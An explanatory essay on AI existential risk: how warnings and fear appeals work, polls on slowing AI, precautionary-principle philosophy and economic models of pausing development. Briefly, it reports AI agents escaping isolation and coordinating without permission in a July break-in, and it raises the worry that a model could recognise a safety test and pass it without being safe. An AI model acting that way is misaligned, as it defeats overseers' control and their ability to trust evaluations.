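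*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Afterward, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. The starting median of 50% suggests that the audience was unusual, and there was no comparison group, so the general public probably would not shift by the same amount.

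None of this shows whether people acted afterwards, which is what the claim about paralysis concerns. Psychologists have studied that question for decades using fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person who received the message ahead of about 61% of those who did not. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the threat and that doing it would work. It was also larger for one-time actions than for habits people have to keep up. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

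An earlier paper, Kim Witte and Mike Allen's *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), gives the paralysis claim a little more support. It found that people reacted most defensively, for example by avoiding or denying the message, when the message frightened them a lot and offered little they could do.

Many AI warnings describe a danger that the people who hear them can do little about on their own. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can stop smoking, but someone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has no equivalent step to take. They can vote, sign a statement or write to a politician, but each of these matters only if many other people do the same. They may also doubt that the politician could help. Nearly two-thirds of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs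 among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a separate poll in which 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. If research on health warnings also applies to AI, a warning that asks for something specific, such as support for a particular bill, should prompt more people to act than one that only describes the danger.

Some campaigners think warnings about AI should not lead with extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for communications and policy groups, argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation. People avoid thinking about death, they write, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in extinction that connects to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

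They may be right about what works, but people who don't act are not necessarily paralysed. Many may think extinction is less likely than nearer harms, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did. The public also doesn't seem especially paralysed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Angry people are usually more ready to act than frightened people, though they don't always act wisely.

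### Whether failed warnings destroy trust

The best evidence that false alarms can be deadly comes from tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) examined tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, probably because some people had stopped taking shelter.

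False alarms seem to matter less for hurricanes than for tornadoes. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, and found that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated. One reason may be that people can watch a hurricane approach for days and judge the danger themselves, while a tornado warning gives them minutes.

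Warnings seem to work better when they state the odds. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants who were given the probability of freezing made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice.

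The risk of raising false alarms is a reason to give numbers, as Hubinger tends to do. If he says the chance of catastrophe within a decade is a little over 10% and no catastrophe happens, he has not raised a false alarm, because he thought that outcome was the most likely. A headline that leaves out the number turns his estimate into a prediction that will probably be wrong.

The weather research applies only partly to AI. A town may get several tornado warnings a year from the same agency and learn within the hour whether each was right, so its residents can form a fair idea of how reliable the warnings are. Nobody can test warnings of extinction this way, but people can test smaller, dated predictions, such as Amodei's worry about a botnet within six to twelve months. If several of those predictions fail, the public could reasonably place less trust in the people who made them. It would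 be less reasonable to hold OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 in 2019 against Geoffrey Hinton, who did not issue it, although people who hear warnings attributed only to "AI experts" may do so anyway.

### Which way the forecasters were wrong

The public can also check forecasts of how quickly AI would improve, and these have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

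Todd was among the forecasters who underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest error was also in mathematics. In December 2024 the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, like the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one such problem in September 2026.

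"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This miss is unfortunate given what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

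Underestimating progress is different from underestimating danger, because a model that solves harder problems than anyone expected might still do what its makers want, and a weaker one might not. According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of speed. That accuracy is not evidence for the ending in which an AI releases biological weapons in 2030. Similarly, company leaders were nearly right about how fast their models would improve, but they could still be wrong about how safe the models are.

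People have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress than overestimated it, which matters for anyone who is calm because they expect to have plenty of time. A government that planned its defences for AI with dangerous hacking ability in 2035 would have a problem if that ability arrived in 2027, even if the danger turned out to be small.

### How many people want AI slowed

Most Americans say that AI is moving too fast. When AP-NORC offered "too fast", "about right" and "too slow", 64% chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Still, 63% said "too quickly", so the extra option seems to have drawn people mainly from the other answers. An Economist/YouGov poll put the figure at 71% in May, according to Tech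 Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The February and September figures are almost the same, even though the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation happened between the two polls. Different pollsters asked slightly different questions, which could hide a modest change. Still, the public's unease about speed was already widespread by February, and there is little sign that the September warnings created it.

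Support for caution rises when a poll offers no middle option. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in 10 voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a similar result for a choice between getting AI right slowly and getting breakthroughs quickly with mistakes. Both questions rightly mention a drawback of going slowly, but few people will choose an option that is described as including mistakes. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, used the plainer question "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?"

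| Poll | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI development is too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, too slowly, or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| Fox News, early 2026 | The *use* of AI is moving too quickly, at the right pace or too slowly | About 60%, about 30%, 6% |
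| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety, innovation or not sure | 76%, 12%, 11% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59%, 25% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10, 2 in 10 |
| Axios, May 2025 | Slowly and right the first time, or quickly with mistakes along the way | 77%, 23% |

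A person who says that AI is moving too fast also commits to very little. They might want training halted, or might only want their employer to stop adding chatbots to everything. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published ten days after Coxon resigned, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

A pause, which falls somewhere between slowing and stopping, is also popular. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Because both figures come from one survey, the gap between them indicates the effect of wording better than a comparison between pollsters would. The phrase "until safety is proven" sets no date, so supporters of the pause could include both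 people who want a short delay and people who want something close to a refusal.

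## Principles for deciding when to decline or delay a technology

Just under two-thirds of Americans in the October 2025 survey supported a pause on AI "until safety is proven". Such a pause would require developers to show that their systems are safe, whereas more often critics have to show that a product is harmful. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about when the burden of proof should shift, mostly with pollution, nuclear power and genetically modified crops in mind.

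### Hans Jonas and forecasts of harm

The German-born American philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology had outgrown the old moral rules. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) argues that commands such as "love thy neighbour" concern people who share a time and a place. A farmer with a plough could not damage the whole earth, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for effects that appeared long afterwards. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, build up and often cannot be reversed, so Jonas argues that people who use it have a duty to find out what it will do. They can never fully meet that duty, because the ability to predict lags behind the ability to build, so he also asks them to admit what they don't know.

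In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas argued that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give more weight to the forecast of catastrophe than to the forecast of benefit. He called this the "heuristics of fear". One reason is that evolution proceeds by small steps and survives many mistakes, while a technology that changes the whole world at once leaves little room to correct one. Technologies also gather momentum, so a choice made freely at the start is hard to reverse. Finally, people may not survive a great disaster, whereas they can live without a great benefit.

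Jonas then asks what people are entitled to gamble. They may bet their own savings, and almost everything they do puts other people's interests at some risk. But *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his view that nobody may make the existence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action". Jonas allows a leader to risk everything to avert a total disaster, but not to make life better. Under this rule, the hope of curing cancer could not justify even a small risk of extinction from AI.

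He asks those who hold new power to develop a "power over power", the ability to restrain their own technology. Because the effects come from the combined actions of millions of people, he expects this restraint to come through public policy more than private conscience. He also asks everyone else not to mock the "alarmists" when a disaster fails to arrive, because they may have helped prevent it, as programmers did with the Y2K bug.

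Jonas derives the duty to preserve humanity from the nature of life, but Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks Jonas never really establishes the metaphysics this requires. Most people already accept that it would be wrong to end humanity, so this gap matters less than it might seem.

John Harris and Søren Holm raise a more damaging objection, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. They argue that people who systematically discount good news will end up with false beliefs. The usual reply is that a scientist wants the truth about a chemical, while a regulator mainly wants to avoid harm and can act on weaker evidence. This reply works if the regulator estimates the danger honestly and is cautious only in responding to it. A regulator who thinks the chance of disaster is 1% should report that figure,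 and can still argue that the risk is too high.

### Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A European conference on the seas adopted a much stronger version in 1994, under which even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if its worst case is sufficiently serious.

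In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein borrows a finer division from Richard Stewart. The last column of the table applies it to AI.

| Version | Rule | What it would mean for a new AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation | Regulators may demand tests before anyone has proved the model dangerous |
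| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Developers stop well short of the scale at which they expect dangerous abilities |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Developers must use the strongest security and monitoring that exist |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Nobody trains the model until its developer has shown that it is safe |

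Someone who says "we should be cautious about AI" could mean any of these. The 2025 superintelligence statement is close to the prohibitory version. OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 would arguably have broken the best-technology rule, because the company had switched off existing safeguards.

Sunstein regards the weak version of the precautionary principle as a truism, though a useful one. Nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. He suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and even stronger evidence might justify controls.

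In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues defend a strong version of the principle, but only for harms that could spread worldwide. For these they want near-certainty about safety before anyone goes ahead, with the burden of proof on the proposer. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, whose harms they think are more limited and better understood. Their reasoning comes from the mathematics of ruin. A gambler who loses everything cannot play again, so a risk that looks acceptable once can become unacceptable when people keep taking it. If each new generation of AI models carried a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving fifty generations would be about 61% (0.99⁵⁰), and the chance of surviving a hundred would be about 37%.

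That calculation assumes that developers learn nothing. If they halved the risk with each generation, the total risk would stay below 2% however long they continued. Near-certainty about the safety of a general-purpose technology is also hard to imagine, and nobody could have provided it for electricity.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Suppose a regulator bans a new drug until its makers prove that it is safe. Some patients whom the drug would have saved may die waiting, so the ban also creates a risk of serious harm that nobody has ruled out. The principle therefore forbids banning the drug, approving it, and every option in between.

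Training a stronger AI model might lead to a catastrophe, but halting the training might delay a treatment or leave hospitals with worse defences against hackers. One can always imagine more alarming consequences of holding back. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, repeats Neil Manson's story in which cutting carbon emissions causes a depression, then chaos, and finally a dictatorship in the United States.

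Sunstein thinks people fail to notice the problem because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing what they might gain. They trust nature more than they should, and they worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about less vivid ones, such as heat waves. This plausibly happens with AI. Agents that break into a company make the news, while nobody can name the patient who would have lived if research had gone faster. But the bias can go the other way, since people who build a technology have its benefits constantly in mind.

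Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle as a shift in the burden of proof that makes firms investigate the dangers of what they sell. Medicines regulators already work roughly like this and still approve drugs, so the principle need not prevent all action once a law specifies which risks count. But such a law has to give the risk from a new drug more weight than the risk from not having it, and that weighting needs a justification.

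John Weckert and James Moor justify restraint on the grounds that the duty not to harm people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. A laboratory that releases a dangerous model harms people, while one that holds back only fails to help. Clarke replies with the case of a well-meaning bystander who is about to set off a bomb by accident. Most people would throw a rock at him if that were the only way to stop him, so the duty not to harm can be outweighed when enough lives are at stake. This is a fair objection to always ranking the duty not to harm first, but the distinction can still matter when the numbers of people harmed and helped are closer.

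Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, came to accept a narrower rule for worst cases to which nobody can assign probabilities. He calls it the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this rule would justify regulating the existential risk from AI even without conclusive evidence.

### Gardiner's conditions, applied to frontier AI

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) tries to defend precaution by limiting when it applies. He starts from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because maximin compares options, it avoids Sunstein's paradox. But it is absurd as a general rule. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The flight to Chicago might crash, so under maximin he should stay in New York.

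Gardiner therefore borrows three conditions from John Rawls. Maximin makes sense when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees, and would face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. In 2006 he added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. He thinks climate change plausibly meets Rawls's three conditions. For the second, he cites estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. According to the economist Thomas Schelling, a loss of that size would mean Americans doubling their incomes in 2062 instead of 2060.

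Maximin applies only when probabilities are unreliable. This is true of extinction from AI, since estimates such as Hubinger's 10% rest on personal judgement. It is much less true of ordinary harms such as fraud or hacking, where investigators can count past cases. Better evidence for Hubinger's figure should not weaken the case for delay. Maximin would no longer apply, but a well-supported 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to delay.

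The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Clarke thinks it rarely holds for new technologies. Supporters of genetically modified crops hoped to feed the world, and opponents did not claim that this goal was unimportant. Similarly, few people are indifferent to faster cures. Jonathan Aldred has proposed reading the condition as met when an outcome is so bad that no gain could make up for it. This reading helps with extinction, but it comes close to assuming what Gardiner needed to show.

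How much people would give up also depends on whether a technology is delayed or refused for good. A two-year delay in training stronger models would leave existing models in use and postpone the extra benefits by about two years. That resembles Schelling's comparison, at least for people who will still be alive, but two years would matter a great deal to a person with a fatal illness. People would give up far more by refusing stronger models for good, so Gardiner's condition supports short delays much better than refusal.

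Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, but maximin favours the cautious option only if its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of going ahead. If one careful company stopped and a reckless one built the same system, the worst case would be as bad as before. Advocates of a halt therefore have to explain how it would bind other developers. A halt also leaves people exposed to other disasters that AI might have helped to prevent, such as a pandemic.

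Clarke notes that Gardiner admits to having no good test for whether a threat is realistic. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking whether it is scientifically plausible, for instance because it resembles something that has already happened. The July break-in is a precedent for agents escaping from isolation and coordinating without permission, but the steps from there to killing everyone remain speculative. This precedent is probably enough to make the threat worth precautions, but critics are right to keep asking about the missing steps.

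Gardiner's principle gives moderate support to a limited, shared delay in training much stronger models, but little support to stopping AI in general. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that precaution is a collection of different practices with no single principle behind them. That may be right about how people use the word, but Gardiner's conditions can still be a good guide to one kind of case.

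### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

People who care about both the dangers and the benefits might prefer the philosopher Lara Buchak's proposal in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019). It counts every outcome but lets a cautious person give the worse ones extra weight.

Her example is a choice between law school and music school. Law offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1 unit, and music a 10% chance of a career worth 10, with failure worth nothing. The standard method multiplies each value by its probability, which gives 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so music narrowly wins. A cautious person might square the probability of success before multiplying. Law then scores 0.99² × 1 = 0.98 and music scores 0.1² × 10 = 0.1. This person would choose music only if the musical career were more than about 98 times as good as the legal one.

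Buchak thinks both attitudes are reasonable when people choose for themselves. She argues that when they choose for others whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should assume as much caution as a reasonable person could have. Future people cannot tell anyone how much risk they would accept, so she favours costly limits on emissions even if the risk of disaster is fairly small.

Giving extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak proposes, seems to suit AI better than maximin, because most of the people who would bear the risk did not choose it, and because benefits such as cures still count. However, this approach needs probabilities, which are missing for AI. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for pessimism. Gardiner's is that the odds are unclear, while Buchak's is that bad outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are clear, so someone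 who rejects the first can still accept the second. Neither reason automatically favours a halt, since delay is the bad outcome for a dying patient who is waiting for a cure.

### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher and leading transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome human limits), proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a reply to the precautionary principle. He values the freedom to innovate highly and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. He argues that decision-makers should count the benefits a restriction would sacrifice, judge natural and technological risks by the same standard, and keep their measures proportionate to the danger. He also wants them to deal with known threats before hypothetical ones and set a time to review each restriction.

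He argues, partly from history, that people learn what an invention is good for by using it, so a regulator who asks for proof at the start will block benefits that nobody can yet describe. Much of this is compatible with the weak precautionary principle, and the duty to review restrictions improves on many calls for a pause.

More's proactionary principle puts known threats before hypothetical ones, which is a problem for extinction risks. They remain hypothetical until they happen, so the rule could leave them at the bottom of the list forever. People can learn by trial and error only if some of them survive the errors. The principle is much more convincing for technologies whose failures are small and visible.

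### The Collingridge dilemma

More wants to wait for evidence of harm, and Jonas wants to act on forecasts. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why both are difficult. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were rare, a city could easily have planned around them, but few people foresaw smog or long commutes. When residents later understood these problems, they already lived in suburbs where they needed a car to get anywhere else.

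Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct, and to look for signs of error, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve this problem. For AI, this advice would favour a trial in one hospital over a contract for every hospital. It also counts against publishing the weights (the numbers that training produces) of a very capable model, because nobody can recall the copies.

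Collingridge's dilemma does not always hold. Early evidence is sometimes good, and governments have occasionally removed a widespread technology, such as leaded petrol. Keeping every decision reversible can also mean never building anything large. Still, Collingridge's argument implies that delay helps only if people learn something in the meantime. A government that halts training for two years without funding research will know little more at the end than it did at the start.

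### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the April 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that humanity should give up some lines of research altogether, not just delay them. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, so governments can watch for them. The technologies that Joy feared, in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), might need little more than knowledge. Their products might also copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He doubted that defences would arrive in time and concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He hoped that international verification and an ethical oath for scientists would enforce it.

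The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that giving up whole fields would sacrifice enormous benefits and require something like a totalitarian state. He argued that work would continue in secret, among the people least likely to be careful. Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as not building machines that can copy themselves in the wild. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had projected technology forward while leaving society as it was. They argued that people respond to new inventions with laws, protests and changes of habit, as they had with genetically modified food.

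Kurzweil's reply is strong against relinquishing knowledge, which is hard to police without intrusive surveillance. It is weaker against relinquishing the largest training runs, which need huge data centres full of specialised chips and in that respect are closer to Joy's nuclear factories than to his garage laboratories. These runs may not remain easier to police, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Brown and Duguid are right that societies adapt, but their argument assumes that the danger develops slowly enough for people to respond.

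### Slowing dangerous work and speeding protective work

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive instead of stopping any of them. Governments and funders would slow technologies that raise the risk of extinction and speed up those that reduce it. The order matters because a vaccine that exists before a dangerous virus leaks is far more useful than one that comes a year later. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022, dividing protective technologies into those that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it and those that replace it. For AI, examples might be better methods of controlling a model, software that repairs security flaws, and a narrow system that does a job without general abilities.

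This approach avoids much of Sunstein's paradox because it treats both action and inaction as risky and focuses on what to do first. Individuals can also act on it, since a researcher or donor can speed up protective work without anyone else's agreement.

The main objection is that people often cannot tell the two kinds of work apart. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop a method of training models on human judgements of their answers. The method made chatbots better behaved but also far more useful, which helped start the commercial race. Software that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first. OpenAI's hacking test showed that even measuring a danger can be dangerous. The proposal works best where the protective use is clearly separate, as with stronger laboratory locks, and less well for general improvements in AI.

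### A checklist, and two cases

These arguments suggest eight questions to ask before declining or delaying a technology. The first two, from Jonas and from Taleb and colleagues, are how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it. The next two, which matter to everyone from Sunstein to More, are how good the evidence is and what benefits would be lost. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, an influential version of the precautionary principle, adds whether there are safer alternatives and whether the process is open and democratic and includes the people affected. Collingridge's dilemma is the reason to ask what the extra time is for, and More's reviews are a reason to ask in advance what would end the delay.

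| Question | Training a much stronger model | Putting chatbots in primary schools |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the worst realistic harm? | Possibly extinction | Children who read, write or reason less well |
| Could anyone undo it? | Not the worst of it | Schools can remove the chatbots quickly, but pupils may need years to catch up |
| How good is the evidence? | Expert judgement and some worrying incidents, with no direct test of the worst case | Schools can run trials and measure the results |
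| What would people forgo? | Faster medical research and other benefits, for as long as the delay lasts | Individual help for pupils and time for teachers |
| Are there safer alternatives? | Existing models, or systems built for one task | Use by teachers only, or by older pupils under supervision |
| What is the time for? | Learning how to control and test such a model | Running trials and training teachers |
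| What would end the delay? | Safety tests that outside experts accept, though nobody has agreed on them | Pupils who use chatbots doing at least as well without them as other pupils |
| Who should decide? | Governments, preferably several together | School authorities, with parents and teachers |

The answers cannot be added up into a score. For the stronger model, the first two are serious enough to justify a delay even if the evidence is quite uncertain, provided that somebody uses the time. The condition for ending the delay is the weak point, because a model that recognises a test might pass it without being safe. Before the delay began, developers and critics would have to agree on what counts as a pass. Otherwise, the delay could turn into a refusal that nobody openly chose. Numerical models can help determine how long the delay should last, and whether one country should begin alone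 depends on what its rivals would do.

Chatbots in primary schools do not meet Gardiner's conditions. The worst outcome is bad but not unacceptable in his sense, and trials can supply the missing probabilities. An ordinary comparison of benefits and harms is therefore enough, with some of Buchak's extra caution because the children have not agreed to the risk. It is sensible to try chatbots in a few schools, compare the pupils with similar ones elsewhere, and delay wider use until the results are in. The comparison should include work that children do without the chatbot, since a pupil can hand in better essays while learning less about writing.

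Some parents would still refuse the technology after a successful trial. For example, a mother may think that children should learn to read from a person because she values the interaction between child and teacher, and that objection does not depend on test scores.

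## Weighing the costs and benefits of delay in numbers

A delay is worthwhile if the danger it removes outweighs what is lost by waiting. Gardiner meant his conditions for cases without reliable probabilities, but people willing to guess at the probabilities can instead use four numbers to judge whether a delay is worthwhile.

Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if work goes ahead now, and p₁ the chance if it goes ahead after a delay. Let r be the extra risk of catastrophe during the wait, and c the share of the good outcome's value that people lose by waiting. Count a catastrophe as 0 and a good outcome today as 1. Going ahead now is then worth 1 − p₀ on average. With a delay, the world has to survive the wait and then avoid the catastrophe, and the good outcome is worth a little less. Delay is therefore better if:

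(1 − p₁)(1 − r)(1 − c) > 1 − p₀

Suppose a delay would reduce the risk from 10% to 8% but add a 0.5% risk in the meantime. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.900. If waiting loses 1% of the benefits, delay has an expected value of 0.92 × 0.995 × 0.99 = 0.906, so waiting is better. If it loses 2%, the expected value of delay falls to 0.897, and going ahead is better. The break-even point is a loss of about 1.7%. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore disagree about this delay because their estimates of the lost benefits differ by one percentage point.

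### Where the four numbers come from

Estimates of p₀ vary widely. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses 75%, but also cites a forecasting group's 25% and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These figures cover different periods and outcomes, which explains only part of the gap. A high p₀ does not by itself justify a delay, because if safety researchers learn nothing during it, p₁ is as high as p₀ and the delay achieves nothing.

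Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI goes from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. The group judged that outside risk assessments and a cap on risk would cut this chance to about 40%. Gan treats those measures as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, for the pause to have that effect, each month of safety research would have to remove about 8.3% of all later danger. The fall to 40% is therefore an assumption of the model and not evidence that pauses work.

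The model is more useful for seeing when a pause helps. Waiting another month is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of living with the existing AI system for that month. At the start of the 18 months, the benefit of waiting is about fifty times the danger from the existing system. By month 16 that danger exceeds the benefit, because the system is already dangerous and little of the danger that new knowledge could prevent is still ahead.

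The quantity r measures the danger of waiting. A pause in training avoids the risk of building a stronger model but leaves the existing one running, and other technologies can also cause catastrophes. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligent AI could reduce most other risks, such as those from synthetic biology. Postponing it therefore tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others.

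*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes the broader argument that once any risky technology exists, further development can lower the risk by producing protective inventions and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. This is a good argument against halting technology in general, but it is less persuasive against delaying one kind, because a country could pause the training of larger models and still develop vaccines.

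The loss from waiting, c, depends on who is waiting. A healthy thirty-year-old can still get nearly all the benefits of a cure that arrives a year late, but someone who dies during that year gets none.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

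Let c be consumption per person, which starts at c₀. AI makes it grow at a yearly rate g, and δ is the yearly chance that AI ends humanity. After T years, consumption is c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Let u(c) be the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, with death counted as zero. The society wants to maximize e^(−δT) × u(c).

Running the AI a little longer costs δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The society should stop when the cost catches up with the gain, which happens when:

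u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so the ratio today is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the right side is 10, and people should use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so the gamble becomes less attractive.

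How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of AI use, at 1% annual risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI use, at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
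| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

At a 2% annual risk, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never start. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and his result for γ = 1 falls from 40 years at the lower figure to zero at the higher one.

In a second model, the society decides whether to accept a one-time risk in order to adopt the AI. If γ is 2, the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption raises that only to 7.1%, because wellbeing has an upper limit. If the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value in this model as extra money does.

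This suggests that people who want to go fast should argue from medicine rather than from economic growth. But in both of Jones's models, society can only use the AI or leave it alone, and he acknowledges that it might do better to wait until safety research had lowered the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model. Houlden corrected the results in August 2025 because a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

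*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up to remove the risk of extinction. Even when the long-run risk seems almost negligible, the planner would give up a substantial share, particularly if AI growth is fast and the planner cares a lot about the future.

### Bostrom on the cost of delay

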